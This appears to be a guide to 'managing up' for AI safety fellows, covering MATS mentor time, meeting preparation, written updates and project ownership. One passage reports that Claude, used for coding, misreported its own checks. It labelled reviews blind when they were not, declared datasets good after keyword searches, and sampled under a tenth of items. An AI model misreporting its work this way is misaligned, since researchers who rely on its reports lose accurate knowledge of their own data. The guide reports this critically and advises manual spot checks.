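# Managing up: how AI safety fellows can use limited mentor time

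## What mentors do for fellows and how much time they have

Managing up means shaping a working relationship with someone senior to make the best use of their limited time. The phrase comes from business, but the situation is common in research, where junior people depend on the judgement of busy senior colleagues. This is especially true of AI safety fellowships, which pair people new to research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI with established researchers for a few months and expect original work at the end. The mentor usually has a full-time job elsewhere and may see the fellow for an hour a week.

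MATS is one such programme, a non-profit that started in late 2021, works mainly from Berkeley and London, and covers AI alignment, security and governance. By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni. Its cohort that summer was its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. In the autumn it moved to three cohorts a year.

A fellow (called a "scholar" in older MATS documents) is the junior researcher. Fellows normally commit 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, work on their own project, hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end. A mentor is the senior researcher who advises the project. Mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from smaller research groups. One or more mentors with a common research agenda make up a "stream", and applicants choose streams much as they would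 PhD supervisors. Research managers are programme staff who meet most fellows and mentors every week to discuss planning and obstacles, and they may report what they learn to the mentor.

After the main programme, selected fellows continue into an extension phase of 6 or 12 months with less mentor contact. MATS (2026) estimated that about 75% of fellows do so and that the extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy by then, so those who continue will need to be able to work with little supervision well beyond the first 12 weeks.

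The idea of managing up goes back to *Managing Your Boss* (Gabarro and Kotter, 1980), which defines it as consciously working with a superior to get the best results for both people and the company, and distinguishes it from flattery and office politics. *Mentoring Up* (Lee, McGee and colleagues, 2016) adapts the idea for universities. It defines "mentoring up" as a mentee's proactive part in a relationship that should benefit both sides and serve a purpose they have agreed on.

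### What a mentor adds

At the start, a mentor's most useful contribution is often a research idea. Learning to come up with good research questions takes years, and a newcomer who borrows one can begin with skills that are quicker to learn, such as running experiments and interpreting the results. Mentors then help fellows decide which experiments to prioritize. Any project suggests far more experiments than one person can run in 12 weeks, and an experienced researcher has a better sense of which ones would settle a question. Mentors also push fellows to pivot away from a direction that isn't working, which is hard to do alone after weeks of work on it.

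Mentors know the literature, so they can point fellows to a paper that already did the experiment. They can also name the baseline that readers will ask about, which is the simple existing method a new one has to beat. They criticise results and catch flaws that the fellow is too close to the work to notice. Later they write references, which carry weight because the mentor has watched the fellow work and may know the people hiring.

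Some of the benefits take longer to show. "Research taste" is the field's name for judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. People usually develop it by making choices and waiting months to see how they turn out, but a fellow with a mentor can compare guesses with an expert's in minutes. A mentor can also name a skill that the fellow had not realised was a skill, and help turn results into a paper. Many people also work better when they have to show somebody what they did that week.

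Much of this can come from research managers instead of mentors. They are well placed to provide the accountability and to help with planning, grant applications and conference submissions. In its review of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS explained that staff had earlier taken over brainstorming, some goal-setting and "rubber-ducking" (listening while someone talks through a problem) so that mentors could concentrate on technical expertise. Fellows in that cohort described research managers who kept asking questions until they found the real cause of a delay, gave feedback on presentations, or helped set up cloud computing. A research manager can also ask whether a project should continue, but judging whether a surprising result is real will more often take a specialist.

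Peers can sometimes be those specialists. Fellows share offices, meals and housing, and another fellow in the same stream can find a bug, recommend a paper or try to refute a result. Several streams rely on this. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works on the theory of how neural networks behave, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. On a pandemic-modelling stream in autumn 2026, the mentor expected a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student to give feedback about once a week. Language models can also do a first search of the literature and will criticise a draft if asked bluntly enough.

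Fellows still need their mentor for ideas from the mentor's own agenda, expert judgement about what to run and when to stop, the hardest criticism, a reference, and the endorsement required to enter the extension phase. It makes most sense to spend the mentor's time on these.

### How many hours a fellow gets

Figures for contact time range from 30 minutes to three hours a week, largely because they measure different things. The current programme-wide figure is in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, which tells winter 2027 applicants to expect at least one hour a week of meetings with their mentor, with more frequent communication on Slack. MATS adds that support varies with the project and the mentor.

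Mentors' meeting time varies and is sometimes less than an hour a week. In mentors' own descriptions of their streams on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, two of the biosecurity streams offered one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes by default, and a third offered 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday. ARC promised at least an hour and said two or three were not uncommon. A MATS research manager has said the usual arrangement is one 30-minute meeting a week, which matches the low end of this range and seems to cover only the scheduled conversation about research.

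The highest figures come from fellows. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked them how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week, and the median answer was 2.0 hours and the mean 3.0. Communicating includes more than meetings, so a fellow with a half-hour slot, a group meeting and a running exchange on Slack could honestly answer two hours. The gap between the median and the mean also suggests that a minority of fellows got much more time than the rest. Fellows made these estimates looking back, and their cohort of 63 was about half the size of the one in summer 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about what a fellow gets now. The one-hour figure has a different weakness, since it is what the programme tells applicants to expect, not a measurement.

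Group meetings make the numbers even harder to compare, because a weekly hour with a mentor may be shared or individual. In summer 2026 Arthur Conmy, who mentors work on testing interpretability methods (techniques for understanding what goes on inside a model), scheduled one hour a week with his fellows as a group and added individual conversations as needed. The mentor of a more theoretical stream offered each fellow a weekly hour alone, plus a two-hour group meeting.

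Set against a fellow's working hours, all of these amounts are small.

| Contact per week | Length of programme | Total contact | Share of the fellow's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 weeks (480 hours) | 6 hours | 1.25% |
| 1 hour | 12 weeks (480 hours) | 12 hours | 2.5% |
| 2 hours | 10 weeks (400 hours) | 20 hours | 5% |
| 3 hours | 10 weeks (400 hours) | 30 hours | 7.5% |

Even in the last row, the fellow spends more than nine-tenths of the programme working without the mentor. The spacing of meetings matters as much as the total time. With one meeting a week, a fellow who takes a wrong turn the day after a meeting can work for most of a 40-hour week before the mentor has a scheduled chance to notice. That is about a twelfth of a 12-week programme. Quick answers on Slack reduce this risk, but only if the fellow thinks to ask.

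### Why mentors cannot simply give more

Mentors mostly take the time from their own research. Among those who answered the winter 2023-24 survey, 74% said mentoring had displaced work on the same projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said an additional fellow would cost them progress on their own projects. With only 20-odd mentors in the cohort, one person's answer moves either figure by four or five percentage points, though the direction is hardly in doubt. MATS described mentor time as its "limiting constraint" and gave it as a reason for rejecting good applicants. (It was short of money for fellows that winter too.)

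Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took ten fellows into the main phase of that programme, working in pairs. Meeting each pair for an hour a week would take him five hours. Meeting each fellow separately for two hours a week would take twenty, or half of a normal working week, before any time spent reading drafts. A mentor with several fellows therefore has good reason to prefer group meetings and written updates.

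The benefits mentors most often named were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. But mentors depend on fellows less than bosses depend on subordinates in Gabarro and Kotter's account, which stressed that the dependence is mutual and that a subordinate's mistakes can badly hurt the boss. Fellows have a stronger motive than mentors to make the arrangement work, because if a project fails, the mentor loses some hours and perhaps a paper, while the fellow may lose the best chance of a reference and an extension.

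### What different mentors want

How to make a mentorship work depends on the mentor. In *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a participant in the summer 2023 cohort wrote that some mentors want an engineer to implement their experiments, some want something like a research assistant to help develop their agenda, and some want a budding independent researcher to find a useful line of work in the mentor's area. Mentors varied in how clear they were about this. Some fellows lost momentum at the start waiting for direction from a mentor who expected them to find their own, and others seemed to get a ready-made project when they would have liked more freedom.

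This is one person's impression of one cohort, but mentors' own descriptions from 2026 show a similar range. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the project direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. Others offer a short list of projects to choose from. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to pick their own project, subject to agreement that it is useful and viable. That mentor would welcome a fellow who arrived in the first week with an ambitious plan of their own, but the cybersecurity mentors would probably not expect one.

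Seniority may be part of the reason. The same participant had the rough impression that junior mentors more often wanted collaborators, while senior mentors with settled agendas wanted people who would either run experiments or set their own direction. One mentor who replied to the essay, among the least experienced at MATS, offered to do things that busier people might not, such as reviewing code. The biosecurity mentor with the Monday and Thursday meetings says they don't debug code and offers strategic direction instead. A fellow stuck on an engineering problem could take it to the first of these mentors, but would need to ask someone else if working with the second.

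Mentors also differ in ways that affect how a fellow should read their behaviour. Some volunteer what they think is going wrong, so their silence is mildly reassuring, while others give their opinion only when asked, so their silence means very little. Some rarely praise anything. A mentor may be strict about publication and relaxed about hours, or the other way round. MATS chooses mentors mainly for the promise of their research, and mentoring experience is only one of several other considerations, so a fellow cannot assume that their mentor has managed anyone before.

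Distance also makes it harder for mentors to notice problems. The participant's team had a mentor on another continent. It was not in the bottom quarter for mentoring time, but openness suffered, because people naturally hide problems and a remote mentor cannot drop by and see that a project has stalled. The team wished it had realised sooner that it could treat the mentor more as a collaborator and less as a boss who needed reports.

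Before the programme starts, the best source on all this is people who have worked with the mentor, and the participant guessed that most would answer a short message with specific questions. Mentors will often describe their style if an applicant asks. Lee and colleagues advise asking the mentor, once the work begins, what they expect of people at that career stage, of the fellow in particular, and of the project. They also advise writing down what the two agree and returning to it often, since expectations change during the work.

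## Preparing and running a mentor meeting

### Agreeing how to work in the first week

The best time to settle how a fellow and a mentor will work together is the first week, before either has put much into the project. One fellow in the winter 2023-24 cohort, who had two mentors, left it too late. The fellow said one mentor just wanted to code and not think about high-level questions, which the fellow was slow to realise. The other was easier to get on with but left the research direction so open that the fellow worked mostly alone. The fellow later told MATS that mentorship had added only a small part of the programme's value. This is only the fellow's side, but ten minutes of conversation in the first week could have revealed both problems. Another fellow that winter would have liked more career advice but admitted to having hardly asked for any.

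A fellow mainly needs to know who chooses the project, how long the search for one should take, and how the mentor works. That includes whether the mentor prefers slides, a document or a message the day before, whether they will read anything in advance, and how quickly they usually reply on Slack.

The answers can differ a lot between streams. Team Shard, a MATS stream led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about five of its 12 weeks in early 2026 on small exploratory experiments before choosing projects. One of its fellows had the impression that most other teams took two weeks at most.

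Telling the mentor how blunt they can be also helps. Neel Nanda, who wrote in 2022 about what makes mentoring calls go well, finds it hard to call a plan overambitious when he doesn't know how the other person will take it. He asks people to invite blunt criticism only if they can cope with it.

Some mentors have put their expectations in writing. A group at New York University told applicants for winter 2023-24 to expect a one-hour weekly meeting for each project, detailed comments on drafts, and replies on Slack typically within 48 hours. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher and MATS mentor, lists the criteria his strong collaborators tend to meet and roughly how much weight he gives each. A fellow who reads such documents beforehand can use the first meeting to cover what they leave out.

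The arrangement can change later. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows.

### Sorting questions by who can answer them

A week of research produces more questions than fit into a half-hour meeting. Fellows can shorten the list by writing beside each question who could answer it, and bringing the mentor only the ones nobody else can answer.

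An AI model can search the literature, explain a method, or suggest why a training run failed. Models tend to flatter the person asking, so Nanda recommends presenting your work as somebody else's when asking a model to criticize it. He also suggests having a second model check the first one's answer.

Fellows need to be more careful when a model reports on their own experiments. A fellow on Team Shard who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all coding in early 2026 found that it often reported checks it had not properly done. When asked for a blind review, in which the reviewer does not know what a dataset is meant to show, Claude frequently put the behaviour in the file name, asked a second copy of itself what behaviour the file showed, and reported the review as blind. Sometimes it called a dataset good after searching for a few likely words without reading the responses. On long, repetitive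 checks, it often looked at less than a tenth of the items.

The fellow used Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, and did not try the same tasks on other companies' models, so the details may not hold for newer models or other companies' models. But a fellow who tells a mentor that a dataset "passed review" on this basis is asking for expert judgement on data no person has looked at. The fellow could read 20 random examples in a few minutes, which would catch the worst cases.

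Other fellows often know things that a search will not find. The same member of Team Shard avoided two dead ends after learning over dinner that other researchers were already pursuing both ideas. Peers can also help rehearse the meeting. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, Chua and Hughes recommend showing slides first to a friend, ideally one with the same mentor, who can guess what the mentor will ask. Their guide is based on what they learned as MATS fellows and afterwards.

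Fellows can take questions about deadlines, computing budgets or friction within a team to the research manager. When MATS first tried out research managers in autumn 2023, the managers asked each fellow every week how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for the mentor. The last question lets fellows raise things that are awkward to say in person.

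Most of the remaining questions call for the mentor's judgement. Fellows can sort their questions too strictly, though. Benjamin (2021) observes in *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors* that many students put off asking for help because they are afraid of bothering someone, while many senior researchers enjoy giving it. A question that is hard to place should probably stay on the mentor's list.

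### Writing the meeting document

The fellow puts the questions for the mentor in a meeting document of about a page, along with the background, the results, a best guess about what the results mean, and the decisions to make. Benjamin suggests setting aside time the day before to prepare, arguing that a lack of clarity holds research back more than slow production does.

The background is for a reader who has forgotten last week's meeting. In *The Stateless Manager*, Nigam (2023) advises PhD students to assume that their adviser remembers nothing about the previous meeting, since an adviser may have dozens of technical meetings a week. The name comes from programming, where a stateless function keeps no record of earlier inputs. Nigam thinks the habit is worthwhile even with an adviser who remembers everything, because a student who explains the problem from the beginning may find a new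 way of thinking about it.

Chua and Hughes open with the decisions from the last meeting and whether the experiments since then worked, so the mentor knows what to think about. If the experiments worked, the mentor will look for sanity checks, control experiments and extensions, and if they didn't, the discussion will be about why.

The results should include enough detail for the mentor to criticise the experiment, such as the exact prompts and the error bars. A conclusion alone is not enough, because it might be wrong. For a success rate *p* measured on *N* examples, Chua and Hughes use the standard error

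SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

and multiply it by 1.96 to get an approximate 95% confidence interval. With a success rate of 60% on 10 examples, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way, which leaves very little to discuss. With 1,000 examples it is 3 points. The formula ignores other sources of variation, including random seeds and the wording of the prompts. The best experimental set-up should come first, and the nine that didn't work can go at the back, however long they took.

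Next, the fellow writes down their best guess, which can be embarrassing to show to someone who knows more. Nanda finds it much easier to react to a plan or a rough explanation than to drive the conversation, and a guess gives him something to correct. He suggests saying up front that the guess probably misses some important details. He also likes to hear what the person has already tried and what others have advised, so that he doesn't repeat it.

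Nanda would rather read such a document during the call than before it. He finds two one-hour calls with no preparation much less effort than one call that needs an hour's preparation. But he was writing mainly about one-off career calls with people he didn't know, and he expected this preference to generalise less than his other advice. A mentor who follows a project for 12 weeks may well prefer to read ahead.

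Reading a document during the meeting works only if it is short. A mentor can read one page in three minutes, but a paper draft would take up the whole meeting. Benjamin advises against going through text line by line in a meeting, unless the mentor likes to work that way, and suggests that the student summarise the main problems and changes in a manuscript instead.

### Asking for specific feedback

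A fellow researching legal liability for AI companies on the nine-week Pivotal programme in London regularly wrote to outside experts for comments. Each expert received a short document setting out the fellow's current thinking, an explanation of what kind of feedback would help, and an estimated reading time of 15 to 20 minutes. The fellow then brought the replies to the weekly mentor meeting, where the fellow and mentor used them to narrow the project.

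The reading time lets a busy person decide at once whether to read it now. The explanation matters more, because the fellow's usual message said only that any comments would be helpful, and a reader could have corrected the grammar or questioned the whole topic.

What to ask for depends on how far along the work is. For a paper, Nanda thinks the best time to get feedback is often when it is still a bullet-point outline, and an engaged mentor can help even earlier, when the fellow is working out the main claims. Chua and Hughes recommend including the paper's current story in the weekly slides and asking for comments again whenever new results change it. Once there is a full draft, it might be more useful to ask whether the second experiment supports the second claim.

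Being specific also means steering the conversation once it has started. Nanda expects about 10% of a mentoring chat to be especially valuable and the rest to be fairly useless, and he thinks the person he is advising knows better than he does which topics are valuable. He wants people to tell him when they already know what he is saying or when he has missed the point. Benjamin notes that mentors often end up steering because they are senior, even though the student has thought about the project far more, and that an agenda is a gentle way to prevent this.

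### Predicting the mentor's answers

After writing down the questions, the fellow can privately guess the mentor's answer to each and write the guess beside it. After the meeting, or during it if there is time, the fellow compares the guesses with the mentor's answers and asks about the differences. Nanda, who had mentored about 50 people by the time of an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends this as a way to learn research taste. A fellow who guesses three answers a week gets 36 comparisons in a 12-week programme.

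The same method works for choosing between project ideas. The fellow and the mentor each score the ideas out of ten without seeing the other's scores, then discuss the ones they disagree on most. Nanda also suggests asking the mentor what prompted an unexpected question or suggestion, and paraphrasing the mentor's advice back to them so that they can correct any misunderstanding.

The weakness is that the fellow learns to predict one person, who may be wrong. Nanda says that many mentors are not great researchers, or have taste that doesn't suit the field the fellow is entering. This is a good reason to ask for the mentor's reasoning as well as counting correct guesses. It also helps to keep the notes and check them after the experiment, since the fellow's guess will sometimes turn out better than the mentor's answer.

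### Slides, documents and written updates

At Team Shard's Thursday morning progress meetings, one pair of fellows had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments in Google Slides, discuss the results with their mentors and brainstorm plans for the next week. They kept a single deck for the whole project and added each week's slides at the front, so they could find earlier results if these came up. They used dozens of simple slides instead of a few crowded ones. One of the pair also recommended an appendix with examples of prompts and training data.

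This fellow found the feedback precise and extremely valuable, but it was sometimes crushing to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The whole week revolved around Thursday, and others on the team said that Friday felt like limbo. (Messages between meetings can catch some of these mistakes sooner.)

Chua and Hughes recommend a very similar routine, but add an agenda that lists topics by priority, with the number of slides and minutes for each, so the mentor can tell whether there is time to go into detail. Fellows who share a meeting should agree beforehand how to divide it. Backup slides hold full prompts, training details and answers to likely questions, and the last slide lists proposed next steps for the mentor to approve or change.

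Chua at first needed one or two days a week to make slides, and later half a day. He thought they were worth the time, partly because while making them he noticed where he needed more samples or had forgotten a control. One reader of the guide replied that rough slides are fine, and that nobody should spend an hour to save the audience five minutes. That seems right about polishing charts, but a recap and an agenda take only a few minutes to write.

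A document that the mentor reads live takes less work to prepare than slides and suits a 30-minute slot better. It also suits policy or theoretical work, where there may be nothing to plot. Slides are better when the discussion depends on several charts, or when a group needs to look at the same thing.

The third option is to send a written update beforehand and keep the meeting for decisions. In the autumn 2023 trial, a research manager turned the weekly answers from Perez's fellows into a short report for him. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins, which suggests that much of what he needed from those meetings could be written down.

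The experiences of two fellows from the following winter support this. One had a mentor who read updates daily and sent ideas several times a week, and called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. The other, who worked remotely, had one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, spent most of it giving updates, and said mentorship had added only a small part of the value. The first mentor also gave much more attention overall, so the difference can't all be due to the format. Written updates don't help if the mentor won't read them, and in that case the fellow should go back to a document read during the meeting.

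### A worked example

The following meeting is invented. A fellow is training a classifier to flag requests for help with hacking. It is right on 92% of 200 test prompts built from the same templates as the training data, and on 61% of 200 prompts that another fellow wrote from scratch. Half the prompts in each set are harmful, so guessing would score about 50%.

In the first draft of the agenda, the fellow writes, "Results on new prompts are bad. Any thoughts?" The mentor would have to spend the first ten minutes finding out what the fellow has already checked.

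The fellow starts with the checks that don't need the mentor. By the formula above, the margins of error are about 4 points for the first score and 7 for the second. The 31-point gap between them has a margin of about 8, so chance does not explain it. A peer reviews the code and finds no mistake in how it handles the new prompts. The research manager confirms that the budget covers more training runs. The fellow reads 30 of the classifier's errors by hand and notices that the harmful requests it missed rarely contain phrases from the templates. The fellow's best guess is now that the classifier has learned the wording of the templates rather than what makes a request harmful.

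All of this fits on one page, and "any thoughts?" becomes three questions.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0-4 | The mentor reads the page. |
| 4-11 | "I plan to retrain with one template missing and see whether the classifier fails on that template. Would that convince you, or is there a better test?" |
| 11-22 | "If my guess is right, should I spend two weeks collecting more varied training prompts, or study the failure itself? I lean towards collecting prompts." |
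| 22-26 | "Which simple method will readers expect me to beat? I would ask a language model directly whether each request is harmful." |
| 26-30 | The fellow repeats the decisions back, and they agree when to meet next. |

The test comes first because the second question makes little sense if the mentor doubts the explanation. The second question gets the most time because its answer commits the fellow to two weeks of work, a sixth of a 12-week programme. The third can move to Slack if the first two overrun.

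Before the meeting, the fellow predicts that the mentor will approve the test and agree to collect more prompts. The mentor approves the test but wants to see the comparison with a language model before the fellow collects anything. If asking a model gets 90% of the new prompts right, the classifier will need some other advantage, such as being cheaper to run, and two weeks of collecting prompts might be wasted. The fellow had put the question about this comparison last because it seemed like a detail for the paper. The comparison takes an afternoon, so the fellow runs it first.

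## Raising problems early and owning the project

### Showing confusion in a meeting

People often nod along to advice that makes no sense to them. Neel Nanda thinks this happens when they focus too much on making the mentor feel good. Nodding along does more harm in a fellowship than in a one-off call, because the fellow may spend the next week acting on the advice.

It helps to say exactly which part didn't make sense. Suppose the fellow in the invented example above is about to compare the classifier with a language model, and the mentor says to match their false positive rates (the share of harmless requests each method wrongly flags). "I'm a bit lost" would leave the mentor guessing where to start. A better reply would be, "I see why we need the comparison, but not why the rates have to match. I'm guessing a method could otherwise look good just by flagging everything. I also don't see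 how to set the language model's rate, since it only answers yes or no."

The guess is right, and the mentor can clear up the doubt in a minute. The classifier gives each request a score, so the fellow can move the cut-off until the classifier wrongly flags as many harmless requests as the language model does. If the fellow had nodded instead of raising the doubt, the mentor might not have found out until a week later that the comparison was unfair.

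The fellow then repeats the plan, perhaps starting with "if I understood you correctly". This needn't be embarrassing, since Nanda is fairly confident that people will misunderstand some details of anything he says.

Fellows find it harder to object when they disagree but can't say why. Nanda is happy to hear that someone is unconvinced even if they can't explain it, because they can then look for the reason together. He expects some of his advice to be wrong, and a fellow who has spent two days reading a classifier's errors may well have noticed something they can't yet put into words. If the fellow and mentor still disagree at the end of the meeting, they can agree on a quick test.

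Nanda also finds that people mention only the doubts that sound rational. If a fellow has stopped believing that the project matters, it would be better to tell the mentor that than to bring a list of technical questions, which won't help much.

### When to write between meetings

Even a fellow who already knows that something is wrong loses time by waiting for the weekly meeting. If meetings are on Thursdays, a fellow who gets stuck on Friday morning and waits loses four of the 60 working days in MATS's 12-week programme (about 7%), and doing that three times would use up a fifth of the programme.

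In his guide to learning interpretability research, Nanda recommends trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a pivot after two days. He wrote this partly for people with no mentor, so the limits are about when to change course, but they are also good times to ask for help. A fellow can ask a peer after five hours and should probably tell the mentor after two days, since mentors are there to help with decisions like dropping a direction. In the example above, the fellow would write on Monday evening and, with a reply by the next morning, lose two days instead of four.

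The limits apply to time since the fellow last learned something, so a failed experiment that rules out an explanation resets them. Five hours suits interpretability, where experiments often take minutes, but it is too short for someone whose training runs take all night. Two days is too long to wait when a fellow finds a bug in results that the mentor has already shown to other people.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez asks junior collaborators to post on Slack after every full day of work, so he doesn't have to rely on them to judge when a problem is serious enough to mention. They write what they did last and how it went, what they plan to do next, and anything that is blocking or worrying them. He may not reply, but he can skim the posts for signs that someone is stuck or working on the wrong thing. He is happy for more experienced people to send occasional messages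 instead.

These messages need their full context. Perez finds that one or two missing details can make an experiment impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for 12 hours or more. Some of his replies take up to a week and could arrive after the next meeting, so it helps to say what you will do in the meantime, as in "unless you object, I'll switch to the smaller model tomorrow".

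A fellow can also ask for a call. Perez lets collaborators book time in his calendar and says their usual mistake is to book too little. One of his fellows on Astra, another research programme in Berkeley, agreed in a reply to the guide. Perez also asks for an individual call every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in a group.

The Team Shard fellow who sometimes lost a day's work between Thursday meetings also suggested replying quickly when a mentor sends a Slack message. Mentors are usually unavailable but have patches of free time, so a mentor who has just written is probably still there and may be able to answer a question that would otherwise wait until Thursday.

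### Why fellows hide problems

The main objection to all this is that the mentor also judges the fellow. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues acknowledged that fellows may be reluctant to reveal problems because mentors evaluate them for progression within MATS and possibly for outside funders. That summer, MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants to its extension phase, mainly based on their mentors' endorsements, the grades for their research plans and whether they had found funding. A fellow who admits to being lost might reasonably worry about being rejected or getting a weaker reference.

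Hiding a problem works only if the fellow can solve it before the mentor notices. Otherwise the mentor finds out later, when there is less time to help, and also learns that the fellow kept quiet. The mentor needs to know about any problem that affects what the project can show or whether it will finish on time. But a fellow who is slow at coding, for example, can get help from a peer instead and lose very little.

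Some mentors give fellows credit for asking for help. Perez counts noticing slow progress and "quickly and shamelessly asking for help" as part of implementation speed, the quality he weights most. He also values people who make good decisions on their own between meetings, so he would not want a fellow to ask him about everything. Other mentors may be less receptive to requests for help, and a fellow can ask about this in the first week.

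MATS has tried two ways of making problems easier to raise. In summer 2023 it offered Scholar Support, a team of five coaches who helped with planning, productivity, careers and communication with mentors. The coaches did not share what they heard with mentors or anyone else who evaluated fellows, so a fellow could admit to a weakness without risking an endorsement. One reader of the retrospective liked that fellows didn't have to trust evaluators to judge their weaknesses fairly. The reader thought it would be even better if evaluators could be trusted with this information, but didn't know how to achieve that.

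The drawback was that the mentor heard about a problem only if the fellow raised it. Coaches didn't normally meet mentors, so they could lose track of what a mentor wanted as the research changed. If two fellows with the same mentor had the same complaint but saw different coaches, neither coach would know the complaint was shared. Coaching meetings were also optional, so fellows who didn't realise they were in trouble had little reason to book one. Although 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one, ten fellows accounted for half the hours. Rocket and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of strict confidentiality were plausibly too great.

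That autumn, MATS switched to research management in the trial with Perez's fellows. A staff member asked each of them the four weekly questions about progress, bottlenecks, computing and feedback, and summarised the answers for him. The fellows didn't have to decide whether a problem deserved a meeting, and it is easier to mention a bottleneck when somebody asks every week. Perez said he learned things from the notes that he would have liked to know earlier. The following winter, another mentor said they had learned about small problems and dissatisfactions from a research manager's weekly check-ins in time for the next meeting. Without the check-ins, the mentor would probably have noticed much later or not at all.

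Fellows lose privacy with these reports. One mentor that winter liked having a check on anything the fellow didn't say directly, and a fellow with something to hide would fear that check. MATS planned to share summaries only with the fellow's consent, and the manager who wrote Perez's reports had fellows edit them first, which protects against misunderstandings. But a fellow may find it awkward to refuse consent, since a missing report could make the mentor suspicious.

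Research managers also help MATS keep track of fellows' engagement, as one of them explains in *What I like about MATS and research management*. A fellow should therefore ask early what the research manager will report to the mentor and to MATS, and whether the fellow can see it first.

If the problem is the mentor, the research manager can take it to a senior colleague. In *About my job*, a senior research manager describes handling difficult situations with fellows and mentors that other managers hand over. In winter 2023-24, MATS also had a community manager for conflicts and personal difficulties, and aimed to keep that support separate from evaluation where appropriate.

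### Who should write the mentor's update

Research managers can also do part of the fellow's job for them. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues (2024), a reader asked whether research managers should gradually stop writing reports for mentors and help fellows write their own. The reader thought that managing a relationship with a mentor was one of the most important soft skills in research, and that fellows would learn it by practising.

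A MATS staff member agreed that managing up was very important and said it was a main focus of research managers' own training. But the staff member leaned slightly against spending much of the 10-week main phase on it, because fellows were extremely short of time and could learn soft skills elsewhere, while the technical mentorship MATS offered was harder to find. The staff member thought a workshop towards the end of the main phase might work, or practice during the extension, which then lasted four months. A second staff member, who had written reports for Perez, already spent a fair amount of time helping fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors.

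The objection that updates take too much time seems weak if it is only about writing them. Twenty minutes a week for 10 weeks is just over three hours, less than 1% of a 400-hour programme. Learning to write them well takes longer, but fellows will have to learn eventually, and they have the most help during the main phase.

A better reason to keep the research manager's report is that fellows leave things out, sometimes without realising they matter. The fellow could write the update on results and next steps, while the research manager keeps asking the four questions and adds anything missing. This would probably take the research manager less time than writing the whole report.

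### What owning a project looks like

A fellow who owns a project proposes the next steps, tracks progress and notices when the plan should change. In the best case Perez describes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, the collaborator comes to the weekly meeting with a ranked list of next steps that are better than the ones Perez would have suggested, and Perez mostly just approves them. A one-hour weekly meeting, plus Slack, is then enough to keep the work on track.

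Ownership is only part of what he looks for. His rough weights are:

| What Perez looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas and running experiments quickly | 45% |
| Getting ideas to work, including choosing good next steps between meetings | 25% |
| Driving the direction of the project, day to day and overall | 20% |
| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other qualities, such as being a good teammate and easy to manage | 5% |

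The weights apply to experimental work on language models other than interpretability, and they change with a person's role. With people new to research, Perez often sets the direction himself and puts more weight on how well they carry it out. He calls some of the criteria a very high bar and says that, after five years of research, he has only recently met them or still doesn't. He thinks most people can become good or great at the criteria in 6 to 18 months, so a fellow probably won't get there during a 12-week programme.

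A fellow can start proposing next steps in the first week. Perez wants a list of them even from people who are unsure what to do, because others at the meeting know less about the project and find it easier to rank ideas than to come up with them. The fellow also gets feedback on their own choices, which they wouldn't get by waiting for instructions.

To continue the invented example, suppose the language model gets 88% of the new prompts right and the classifier still gets 61%. A weak proposal would be: "The language model did better, so I'll keep improving the classifier and maybe collect more data." It has no order or time limit, and no result would make the fellow stop. A stronger one might be:

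1. Half a day: work out what 10,000 requests would cost with each method. If the classifier isn't at least ten times cheaper, I'd drop it and study the language model's mistakes instead.
2. Two days: get 100 varied training prompts from two other fellows, retrain the classifier and test it on the same 200 prompts as before. If accuracy rises by less than 10 points, I wouldn't spend two weeks collecting more.
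3. If both go well: start collecting.

The quickest test comes first because it could end the work on the classifier by lunchtime. The limit is 10 points because a smaller rise on 200 prompts could easily be chance. The mentor can approve the whole list in a minute, or say that five times cheaper would be enough.

### When ownership becomes drifting

Fellows who own their projects can drift if nobody else reviews their decisions. One fellow in winter 2023-24 had an encouraging mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow enjoyed the freedom but thought more involvement could have helped, and got enough guidance from another fellow, the research manager and talking to others in the cohort.

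New researchers are especially at risk because, as Nanda observes, they often become confident in a direction well before they learn to recognise bad ideas. A confident fellow may see no reason to ask anyone. Fellows can check their work between meetings against Perez's standard, which is whether the mentor would strongly endorse what they did that week. If the plan surprises the mentor two weeks in a row, the fellow should write more often. A fellow who can't even guess what the mentor would think has probably been working alone for too long.

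A fellow can change plans without drifting. A supervisor on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge tells fellows that it is fine to drop one project for a better one, as long as they do it on purpose. The mistake is to work on both for months and then notice that the first, which was supposed to matter most, is still unfinished.

The risk grows in the extension phase, when fellows see less of their mentors. In *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, one fellow called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time to explore. Output fell below their own expectations for a third of the fellows in that cohort, met them for a third and exceeded them for a third. Some of those who fell short may have set very ambitious goals or had bad luck with experiments, so this doesn't show that a third of the cohort drifted.

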